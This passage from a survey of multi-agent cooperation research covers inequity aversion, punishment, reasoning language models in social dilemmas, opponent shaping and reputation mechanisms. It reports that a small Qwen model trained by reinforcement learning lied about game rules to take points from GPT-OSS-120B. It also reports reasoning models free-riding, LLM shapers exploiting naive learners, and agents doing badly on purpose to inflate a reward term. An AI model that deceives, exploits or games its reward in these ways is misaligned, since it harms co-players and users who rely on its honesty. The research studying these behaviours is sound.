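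Hughes and colleagues instead borrowed a model of human fairness from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. Each agent learns from

own reward − *E* × (average amount by which co-players are ahead) − *G* × (average amount by which co-players are behind),

where a co-player who isn't ahead, or isn't behind, counts as zero in that average. *E* measures something like envy and *G* something like guilt. In the running game with *G* = 1/2 and no envy, a lone defector's 3 points feel like 1.5, because it is 3 points ahead. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* and defecting 1 + 0.5*q*, so cooperation is better when *q* is above 2/3. Guilt has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Two guilty learners that start at 0.9 end up cooperating, while two that start at 0.5 still end up defecting.

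Envy by itself only makes being exploited worse. It can help when agents are able to punish each other, because an envious agent gains from lowering the reward of a co-player that is ahead. Hughes and colleagues tested both motives with groups of five agents. Any agent could give up 1 point, the value of one apple, to take 50 points from another. Since rewards arrive at different times, the agents compared running averages of their rewards in which older rewards counted less.

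In the first game, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Ordinary learners failed to solve this problem. In groups of guilty agents, two of the five cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help, since fining an agent doesn't teach it to clean. In the second game, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that is stripped bare never recovers. A single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much, while guilt helped only slightly. The effects disappeared when the experimenters delayed the guilt or envy signal, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from immediately penalizing agents for harm that would otherwise show up much later.

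Other agents can exploit agents with kinder rewards, and how badly depends on the reward. In the running game, an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs cooperates whatever the other agent does. Against a naive learner it ends up with 0 while the naive learner gets 3. The agent was trained only to maximise the total, and 3 is better than the 2 from mutual defection, but its owner would be better off with a selfish agent. The guilty agent with *G* = 1/2 loses less. It cooperates until the naive learner's *q* falls below 2/3 and then learns to defect too, so the pair ends in mutual defection. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are quite exploitable, because cooperation in Cleanup needed a group of mostly guilty agents. These rewards therefore suit teams with one designer better than open settings where anyone can bring an agent.

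Agents could also give each other some of their own points. If one agent offers *t* points whenever its co-player cooperates, the co-player's gradient becomes −1 + *t*. Any transfer between 1 and 2 leaves both better off, because the giver gains 2 from the co-player's cooperation. If both offer 1.5, the transfers cancel out and each keeps 2. But a naive learner loses the points immediately, while the benefit comes later, through the co-player's learning. It therefore learns to stop giving points unless it takes that learning into account. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) studies agents that must learn which incentives to give.

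### Adaptive punishment

Punishing has the same drawback as paying. The punisher gives up some of its own reward, while everyone benefits if the defector reforms, so each agent would prefer to leave punishing to others. In Harvest, the fines also destroyed a large part of what the group had gained. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* that just giving independent learners a punishing action often fails to make them cooperate. Some earlier methods gave agents a bonus for punishing, but in one of the paper's tests, two agents trained by such a method punished every action and never learned to play the game.

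In their own method, the agent punishes according to a fixed rule instead of choosing when to punish. Each agent first trains a neural network to predict which of a co-player's possible actions would hurt the agent's own reward most. The network assigns each action a probability, and an action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The network is then frozen, and the agent follows the rule.

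The rule sets how often to punish and how hard. The agent begins by punishing every defection. It divides the game into time windows and counts a window as a failure if the co-player still defects often and no less than before. The chance of punishing is one minus the share of past windows that failed. The size of the fine depends on how high the network rated the action. In a public goods game with partial contributions, the agent imposed the full fine for giving nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 of it for two small contributions, and no fine for a full contribution.

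Tang and colleagues derive when this works in a public goods game with five players. Each can put 1 point into a pool, which is tripled and split equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. A player that keeps its point receives a fine *f* from each of its four co-players. The gradient towards contributing is therefore

0.6 − 1 + 4*f*,

which is positive when *f* is above 0.1. The cost of punishing others drops out, because the rule imposes it whether or not the agent contributes. In simulations the agents needed somewhat larger fines. They cooperated fully at *f* = 0.3 or more for every punishing cost tested, up to 1.4, but at *f* = 0.2 only when the cost was 0.4 or less. A high cost apparently makes learning harder even though it doesn't change the incentive.

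They also tested the method in four games on a grid:

- In the coin game, two agents earn 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other 2.
- In the snowdrift game, an agent that clears a pile of snow pays 4 points and all four agents get 6.
- In the stag hunt, a hare is worth 1 point to the hunter, and a stag, which takes at least two of the four agents, is worth 10 shared points.
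- In the foraging game, some of the twelve agents can pick forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently reduces everybody else's berries from 3 points to 1.

The method did best in all four games. A rival method in which agents learn to mix their rewards came close in some, but did worse than plain independent learning in the foraging game. The table shows the group's total reward in each game, and the results when the experimenters removed part of the method.

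| | Coin game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained network identifies defection | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| Punishes every defection it identifies | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from identifying defection correctly. Adjusting how often agents punish made almost no difference when all of them used the method, because they soon stopped defecting, leaving little to punish. The adjustment helps by saving money against co-players that don't respond to punishment. These totals leave out the fines and the cost of imposing them, so they overstate what the agents earned while they were still learning.

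Against an agent that defects at a constant rate, however, every window is a failure, and the rule lowers the chance of punishment to zero. An owner who sends in such an agent is therefore fined a few times and then exploits the group freely. The derivation also assumes that everyone follows the rule. An owner who switched off punishment in one agent would avoid the losses from punishing and still benefit from the others' enforcement, so the method solves the problem of who punishes only where somebody can require all agents to run it. Tang and colleagues note that they tested it only in fairly simple environments.

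### Do language models that reason more cooperate less?

Language models do not start from random play, because their training text includes a great deal about fairness and game theory. Two studies in 2025 found that reasoning moved them towards defection. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game with four players, 100 times in each condition. It contributed 96 percent of the time when it answered directly and 33 percent when they led it through 15 reasoning steps. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. They then compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same companies. The figures are the number of trials out of 100 in which the model cooperated.

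| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

A player that values only its own payoff should defect in a one-off game, so the reasoning models' results in such games don't show that they reason badly. The results of the repeated games are more worrying. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding (profiting from their contributions without making its own), and it also reduced their cooperation. But Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the game would be repeated, only that future interactions were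 uncertain, so the experiment hardly tests whether reasoning helps a model see the value of reciprocity.

The other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds with access to the history of play. In every round, each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally within the group. In the sanctioning group, an agent could use one token to add 1 to another player's payoff or subtract 3 from it. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in the original experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. In one explanation, it wrote that contributing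 nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

The three o3-mini variants were less extreme, averaging between 9.3 and 12.6 tokens, and one of them never free-rode. Two of the five reasoning configurations had only one run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from other features of how that company trained its models. The small drop for Claude in Li and Shirado's table also suggests that training matters.

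*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) supports that reading. Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games, most of them repeated for a known number of rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company behind a model explained more of the variation than its size or whether it reasoned. Turning on thinking made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without it and 26.5 percent with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point. The highest and lowest rates are harder to compare because the nine frontier models faced only fixed strategies, once per pairing, while the other 16 also played each other.

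Affonso also measured how each model responded to its co-player's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 percent after defection. This gap of 0.88 is well above the 0.56 needed to make cooperation worthwhile in the running game at δ = 0.9. GPT-5 Nano had a gap of about 0.01, so a learner facing it would do best to defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth, which was the last.

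In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to their partner's strategy than older models without reasoning did. They also always cooperated in a control game where cooperating was in their own interest, which the older models did not always do. Reasoning seems to make models more responsive to incentives, which lowers cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once but can support it when the partner reciprocates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that removing the reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B did not ensure cooperation either.

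Incentives don't explain every failure to cooperate, however. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models on a task where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 still withheld help, and it used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private notes, although the task involved no market.

A company that wants cooperative models might train them on a shared reward, the simplest remedy above. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did this with a 120-billion-parameter model in *Avalon-M1*. Up to nine copies worked together as an organisation on tasks such as software and research, and every copy received the same credit for the result. At several points during training, the researchers also tested the model on social dilemmas that were not in its training. In a public goods game, contributions rose from about half of the endowment at training step 50 to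 81 percent at step 100, fell to 31 percent at step 150 and recovered to about half by step 200. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout.

In a stag hunt that needed six of eight players, the share of players choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent. Over the same period, the model's reasoning grew from about 700 to 1,100 words per agent. The reasoning focused more on the risk that the others would not turn up, but not more on self-interest.

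## How can an agent influence what its partner learns?

In opponent shaping, an agent acts or learns in ways that influence what its co-player learns, whereas a naive learner assumes that its co-player's policy is fixed. Despite its name, the method works on partners as well as rivals. Agents have used it both to teach co-players to reciprocate and to exploit them.

### Looking one update ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first method of this kind. A LOLA agent improves the payoff it will get after its co-player has taken one more learning step, whereas a naive learner improves its payoff against the co-player's current policy.

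Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected payoffs. LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner whose next step will be

Δθ₂ = η ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the co-player's learning rate. The agent therefore maximises *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). For small steps, and with a learning rate of α, its own update comes to

Δθ₁ = α ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + αη (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂)(∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

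The first term is the naive learner's gradient. The extra term multiplies how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy changes by how far the agent can redirect that change when it alters its own policy.

In a single prisoner's dilemma the second quantity is zero. The co-player's gradient towards cooperating is −1 whatever the agent does, so there is nothing to redirect, and LOLA agents learn to defect like everyone else. In a repeated game the agent can respond to the co-player's last action. Suppose it cooperates with probability *p*₁ after the co-player has cooperated and *p*₀ after it has defected, while the co-player cooperates with probability *q*. In a very long game the co-player's gradient is then 2(*p*₁ − *p*₀) − 1, which the agent can make positive by widening the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀. Filling in the payoffs of the running example, LOLA changes the two probabilities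 in proportion to

*p*₁: −*q* + 2η(2 − *p*₁ + *p*₀)

*p*₀: −(1 − *q*) − 2η(2 − *p*₁ + *p*₀).

The naive parts, −*q* and −(1 − *q*), lower both probabilities, because cooperating always loses the agent a point. The extra term raises *p*₁ and lowers *p*₀. If all three probabilities start at one half and η is 0.25, the two terms add up to +0.5 for *p*₁ and −1.5 for *p*₀. The agent learns to answer cooperation with cooperation, and it stops cooperating with defectors faster than a naive learner would. Once *p*₁ exceeds *p*₀ by more than one half, the co-player starts learning to cooperate. But if the anticipated step η is below 1/8, the immediate loss outweighs the extra term at the start and *p*₁ falls too.

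Foerster and colleagues used payoffs 3 points lower than those in the running example, so 3 is added to their results here to make them comparable. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 points a round, close to the 2 from full cooperation, while pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02. The LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the naive learners. Nobody had programmed in tit-for-tat, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers were surprised when the agents rediscovered it.

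Foerster and colleagues also paired the two learning rules with each other. The table gives the row player's average payoff per round.

| | Co-player learns naively | Co-player uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learning** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

LOLA is the better choice in both columns, so an owner who cares only about their own agent's payoff has reason to switch to it. A naive learner also does better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, although the LOLA agent gets the larger share.

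### What LOLA has to assume

To calculate the extra term, a LOLA agent needs the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which competitors would rarely share. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tested agents that estimated the co-player's policy from its past actions. In the coin game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, agents with full access took their own colour about 80 percent of the time. Agents that relied on estimates did so about 60 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from collecting coins regardless of colour.

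The calculation also involves second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks and are noisy when an agent has to estimate them from sampled play. It extends only one update ahead, so a LOLA agent can't plan how to teach its partner over many updates.

A deeper problem arises when both agents try to shape each other, because each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to steer the other without having to adapt itself. How much harm this does depends on the game. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that a LOLA agent tends to go straight to push its co-player into swerving.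 This earned 0.94 points against a naive learner, but when two LOLA agents played each other, each lost an average of 85.96.

An obvious fix is to assume that the co-player uses LOLA too. But that co-player would then be wrong about the agent, and fixing that takes a third level, and so on. Each level needs higher derivatives, and Willi and colleagues showed that the sequence doesn't always converge, even in simple games. In Foerster and colleagues' test, an agent one level up scored 1.83 against an ordinary LOLA agent, which scored 1.86. Both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other.

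Willi and colleagues avoided the regress by training neural networks to produce a pair of updates, each of which correctly anticipates the other. These updates worked over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA. Agents using them earned close to the maximum total in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but did not find tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can also push agents away from stable resting points of a game, as LOLA can. Researchers had wrongly blamed this fault on LOLA's inconsistency.

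### Shaping over many updates

An agent can also learn by trial and error to shape its co-player's learning, without a formula for how the co-player learns. In M-FOS, a method from Lu and colleagues, the agent plays a meta-game on top of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each move of the meta-game, it chooses a complete policy for the next episode. The co-player then updates its own policy, and the agent chooses again. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm or a genetic algorithm searches for the way of choosing policies that gives the agent the highest total score over 100 episodes. Neither algorithm differentiates through the co-player's update. A policy that loses points early on can still raise the total if it makes the co-player more cooperative later.

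The payoffs are again those of the running example minus 3. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged 2.49 points a round and its co-player averaged 0.86, less than the 1 point that permanent defection guarantees. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between extortion and outright defection. A naive learner adjusts in small steps, so it was always responding to a policy M-FOS had already dropped. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that found its best reply every time, M-FOS played something close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy and earned 2.29.

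M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm also beat LOLA, by 2.27 to 0.91. When M-FOS was trained by reinforcement learning instead, it and LOLA both earned just below 2.

Two M-FOS agents trained together reached 1.99 each and played roughly tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues started each agent against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. So the same method can produce agents that exploit or agents that reciprocate, depending on the opponents they train against. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes this pattern.

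Language models can also learn this kind of exploitation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea into a method called ShapeLLM and tested it on Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. A shaper and a naive learner, both copies of this model, played five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode, and the shaper only after all five. The shaper had no access to the naive learner's weights, but its prompt contained the last pair of actions and a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

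Two naive learners playing the prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its co-player earned 0.10. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, then reduced it slowly until it was earning almost all the points. Extortion alone could not have pushed the co-player below the mutual-defection payoff of 1. As with M-FOS, the co-player's loss came from learning in small steps from recent experience.

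Garcia Segura and colleagues got similar results when they varied how cooperative the victim was at the start. The shaper also won nearly every round of matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which two naive learners broke even. Giving an ordinary learner the same running count did not produce these effects.

Shapers also helped their partners when it served their own interests. In a stag hunt, 90 percent of naive pairs settled on hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on the stag, which raised both players' average payoff from 1.30 to 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the experimenters raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, the shaper led the naive learner to cooperate and cooperated in return. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs worked badly, because the shaper ended up cooperating while the naive learner defected. The experiments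 used one small model that gave single-word answers in two-action games, and the shaper always played against a naive learner. They show that language models can be exploited this way, but not how easily it would work on a large model or one that also shapes.

M-FOS needs no knowledge of the co-player's learning rule, but in games like the prisoner's dilemma it takes the co-player's current policy as input. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement as well in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They trained a network to serve as a learning rule. After each match, the network takes in the agent's own record of play and payoff table and outputs how much to raise or lower each action's probability. In tournaments over five games, this rule had the best average score, ahead of rivals that had access to their co-players' policies.

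The rule cooperates with copies of itself, but this is weaker evidence for self-interested cooperation than it would be if each copy had been trained on its own payoff. During the 40 percent of training that the rule spent against itself, Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of both payoffs, which makes cooperation worthwhile without any shaping.

An agent can also try to steer its co-player's beliefs instead of the co-player's parameters, as the method in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) does. The method improved behaviour in some controlled mixed-motive games but was sensitive to its settings in more complex games with hidden roles.

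### Caring about a co-player in proportion to how things have gone

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduced shaping to a small change in an ordinary policy-gradient method. Such methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An action's advantage is how much better the agent does by taking it, counting later rounds, than it would on average from the same situation.

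The derivation assumes that the co-player wants to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. An agent that changes what the co-player stands to gain from each action therefore changes what the co-player does, with no need to simulate its learning. After some approximation, the agent's advantage *A*₁ in round *t* becomes

*A*₁(*t*) + βγ [γ*A*₁(*t* − 1) + γ²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …] *A*₂(*t*).

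*A*₂ is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket adds up how well the agent has been doing, with recent rounds counting most. If that sum is positive, the agent learns to take actions that also help the co-player, and if it is negative, the agent learns to take actions that hurt the co-player. The agent therefore reciprocates the co-player's recent effect on it.

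In the running example, this works like the weight *w* that an agent can put on its co-player's payoff, except that the weight now changes with the history of the game. With a fixed weight, the gradient towards cooperation is −1 + 2*w*. Here *w* is βγ times the bracket. Suppose both players have been choosing at random, so that each expects 1.5 points a round, and take β = 2 and γ = 0.9. Counting only the last round, the agent's position is then:

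| Last round (agent, co-player) | Agent's advantage | Weight on co-player's payoff | Push towards cooperating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1.5 | −2.43 | −5.86 |
| Defected, cooperated | 1.5 | 2.43 | 3.86 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −0.81 | −2.62 |

Like tit-for-tat, the rule pushes the agent toward cooperating if its co-player cooperated in the last round and toward defecting if it defected. Duque and colleagues found that agents trained with this rule played the repeated game much like tit-for-tat. In the coin game, the agents cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperated, and agents that always defected could not exploit them.

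Duque and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the policies, LOLA's extra term has a similar form, a product of the two agents' advantages. They proved that their own extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't disturb agents that have already reached one. The rule can therefore influence which equilibrium learners reach, but it doesn't help a pair already in permanent mutual defection, which is also a Nash equilibrium.

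Adding a term for each co-player extends the formula to larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those given a bonus for backing green companies. However, the original simulation was hardly a social dilemma, so the researchers multiplied the effectiveness of climate spending by 70. The result is therefore weak evidence about actual climate policy.

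### Training language models to reciprocate

Advantage Alignment needs only quantities that reinforcement learning already estimates, so it takes little enough computation to use on language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) chose it for that reason in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, noting that LOLA's computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters. They first tested what plain reinforcement learning does to language models, then whether Advantage Alignment does better.

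They used three games of ten rounds each. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that a model could not simply recall the textbook answer. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently, without talking. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1 point.
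2. Each sends the other one message, which may be true or false.
3. Both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.
4. Both see the hands and requests before the next round begins.

The players do best together if they tell the truth about their hands and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, but each has the winning hand half the time, so both average 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. In any one round, the player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for all ten coins, and the other loses 50.

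Plain reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. Each model trained against itself, with each agent rewarded only for its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out fairly cooperative and gradually shifted to defecting. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other their hands honestly but still asked for every coin.

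Lying emerged in training when fooling the co-player earned points. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the small model was taking points from the large one. Some of its messages misstated the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in an example that the researchers examined, it had worked through the arithmetic without checking whether the claim was true. The same thing happened in a single run against GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps. Both targets ran at a low reasoning setting, which probably made them easier to fool. The small model was rewarded for points, and nobody had instructed it to deceive.

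Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen agents with Advantage Alignment. For comparison, they trained cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared-reward cooperator with its own kind | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared-reward cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
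| Advantage Alignment with its own kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with shared-reward cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The shared-reward cooperators did best among themselves and worst against a greedy agent. Small learners given more prosocial rewards have the same weakness. The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gain from cooperation but lost very little to greedy agents. In one recorded game, an agent answered a greedy request with a greedy one, then returned to sharing once its co-player did.

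Advantage Alignment agents also withstood an agent trained specifically to beat them. When Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new model against it with plain reinforcement learning, the new model learned to cooperate. The same procedure had taught a model to mislead GPT-OSS-120B. Prompting was a poor substitute for Advantage Alignment training. A model that was only told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the other two games.

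Without the shaping term, every run turned greedy, and Trust-and-Split earnings fell to 29 points. In Split No-Comm, playing half of the training games against earlier versions of the agent prevented a collapse. In Trust-and-Split, agents learned almost nothing unless the experimenters compared games that had the same hands, which separates the effect of an agent's choices from the luck of the deal.

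The method was not reliable, however. In Trust-and-Split, 2 of 8 training runs ended up greedy. If those two earned the greedy 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 combines six runs that cooperated almost fully with two that failed. The settings that had worked for Qwen also failed on Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters from a different family. All three Olmo runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Piche and colleagues had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so better ones might work, but so far the evidence for Advantage Alignment in language models comes only from Qwen 2.5.

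If β, the strength of the shaping term, is too large, an agent can increase the term by doing badly on purpose. The term multiplies the sum of the agent's past advantages by the effect on the co-player, so when both are negative, the product is positive.

The agents also took advantage of co-players that never retaliate. The 44.9 to 37.1 split in the table is mild, but in Split No-Comm they earned 134 points against an unconditional cooperator's 103. This is expected of self-interested agents, since exploiting such a co-player brings no later penalty. The agents learned to reciprocate with co-players that enforce reciprocity, but they would still exploit an overly trusting one.

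Advantage Alignment also requires the co-player's advantages during training, and computing those requires the co-player's rewards. A developer who trains copies of one model against each other has this information, but a firm whose agent meets a competitor's agent usually doesn't. After training, the agent needs only what it observes in the game.

### Varied co-players in place of a shaping rule

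Every method described so far adds something to the learning algorithm. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) got cooperation from standard reinforcement learning by changing only whom the agents trained against. The agents were small recurrent networks, which carry a memory of the game so far, and each game was 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

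Agents trained in this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues tested each step in the process separately.

The first agent was trained only against the random fixed strategies. It couldn't know in advance which one it would face, so it learned to work this out from the first rounds and switch to the best reply within the same game. Its weights stayed fixed during a game, so it adapted only through its memory. In effect, it learned quickly within each game and, like a naive learner, adjusted to whatever its co-player did.

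When Weis and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one.

Finally, two of these extorters trained against each other, and both became more cooperative, first within each game and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next. The three-to-one extorter from the running example shows why. It cooperates with probability 5/7 after its co-player cooperates and never after its co-player defects. That difference of 0.71 is above the 0.56 that makes cooperation worthwhile at δ = 0.9. Two fixed extorters can't respond to this incentive, so they end up defecting permanently. Two learning extorters each learn to cooperate more because it earns them more, and their attempts to extort each other end in mutual cooperation.

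Two further experiments removed the need to adapt, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against other learning agents, so they faced too little variety to have a reason to learn to adapt during a game. In the other, the agents kept the varied co-players but received a description of each one at the start. They had nothing to infer, so they did not develop the adaptability that makes an agent open to shaping. The second result is more informative because it shows that variety alone is not enough. Uncertainty about the co-player, normally a nuisance, was also helping to produce cooperation.

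The evidence covers a single game with two actions, and the last step, in which two extorters learn to cooperate, was less reliable with one of the two learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. With their own algorithm, in which an agent predicts how the game will continue and favours actions with good predicted results, the extorters moved steadily towards cooperation. With a standard policy-gradient method, they also started to cooperate, but some pairs later returned to defection.

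Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could come to cooperate in the same way, since they already adapt in context and have trained on many kinds of behaviour. They did not test this. The greedy language models of Piche and colleagues don't settle the question either, because each had trained only against itself, much like the agents in the experiment without varied co-players.

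## Do reputation, mediators and contracts keep agents cooperating?

Opponent shaping and varied training partners change how agents learn, while a cooperation mechanism changes the game so that even a purely self-interested agent can do best by cooperating. Repetition is one such mechanism, but it requires the same agents to keep meeting. Reputation works between strangers who meet only once, as long as each goes on to meet others. Mediators and contracts can work in a single round.

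### Reputation

Under direct reciprocity, an agent cooperates with those who cooperated with it, while under indirect reciprocity it cooperates with those who cooperated with others. If an agent in the running game meets a new co-player every round, each co-player can see the agent's record, and everybody defects against known defectors, then the calculation is the same as for grim trigger, and cooperating is rational when δ is at least 1/2.

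Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, for a game in which one player of each pair can give up points to help the other. Public records can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least the helper's loss divided by the other player's gain. In the running game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the co-player 2, so the threshold is again 1/2. If only the two players involved know what happened, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

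A bare list of past actions doesn't deter defection, because an agent does better to cooperate with a known defector than to punish it. The agent earns 1 by defecting against a known defector and 0 by cooperating, but defecting also puts a defection on its own record. If its next co-player responds by defecting, the agent loses 2 points, an expected loss of 1.6 at δ = 0.8, which is more than the 1 point it gained.

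The remedy is to consider whom an agent defected against. Under the standing norm, which Robert Sugden described in 1986, everyone starts with a good name and loses it only by defecting against somebody who has one. An agent can then punish a defector without losing its own good name. But the norm requires a lot of information, because to judge whether B was right to defect against C, an agent must know whether C had a good name, which depends on whom C had defected against, and so on. Agents also have to agree about who has a good name. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues showing that a well-known family of eight such norms can become unstable when agents have private, error-prone information and their opinions of each other diverge.

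### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the running game, a good plan is for the mediator to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects | Co-player delegates |
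|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the co-player delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by choosing not to delegate, so both delegating is a Nash equilibrium.

Delegating is also safe, because the mediator defects if the co-player acts alone, and the delegating player then earns the same as it would by defecting itself. So it doesn't need to trust the co-player, whereas in the repeated game it would. If the mediator instead cooperated for a lone delegator, the co-player could earn 3 by defecting, and delegating would be no better than cooperating in the original game.

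### Contracts

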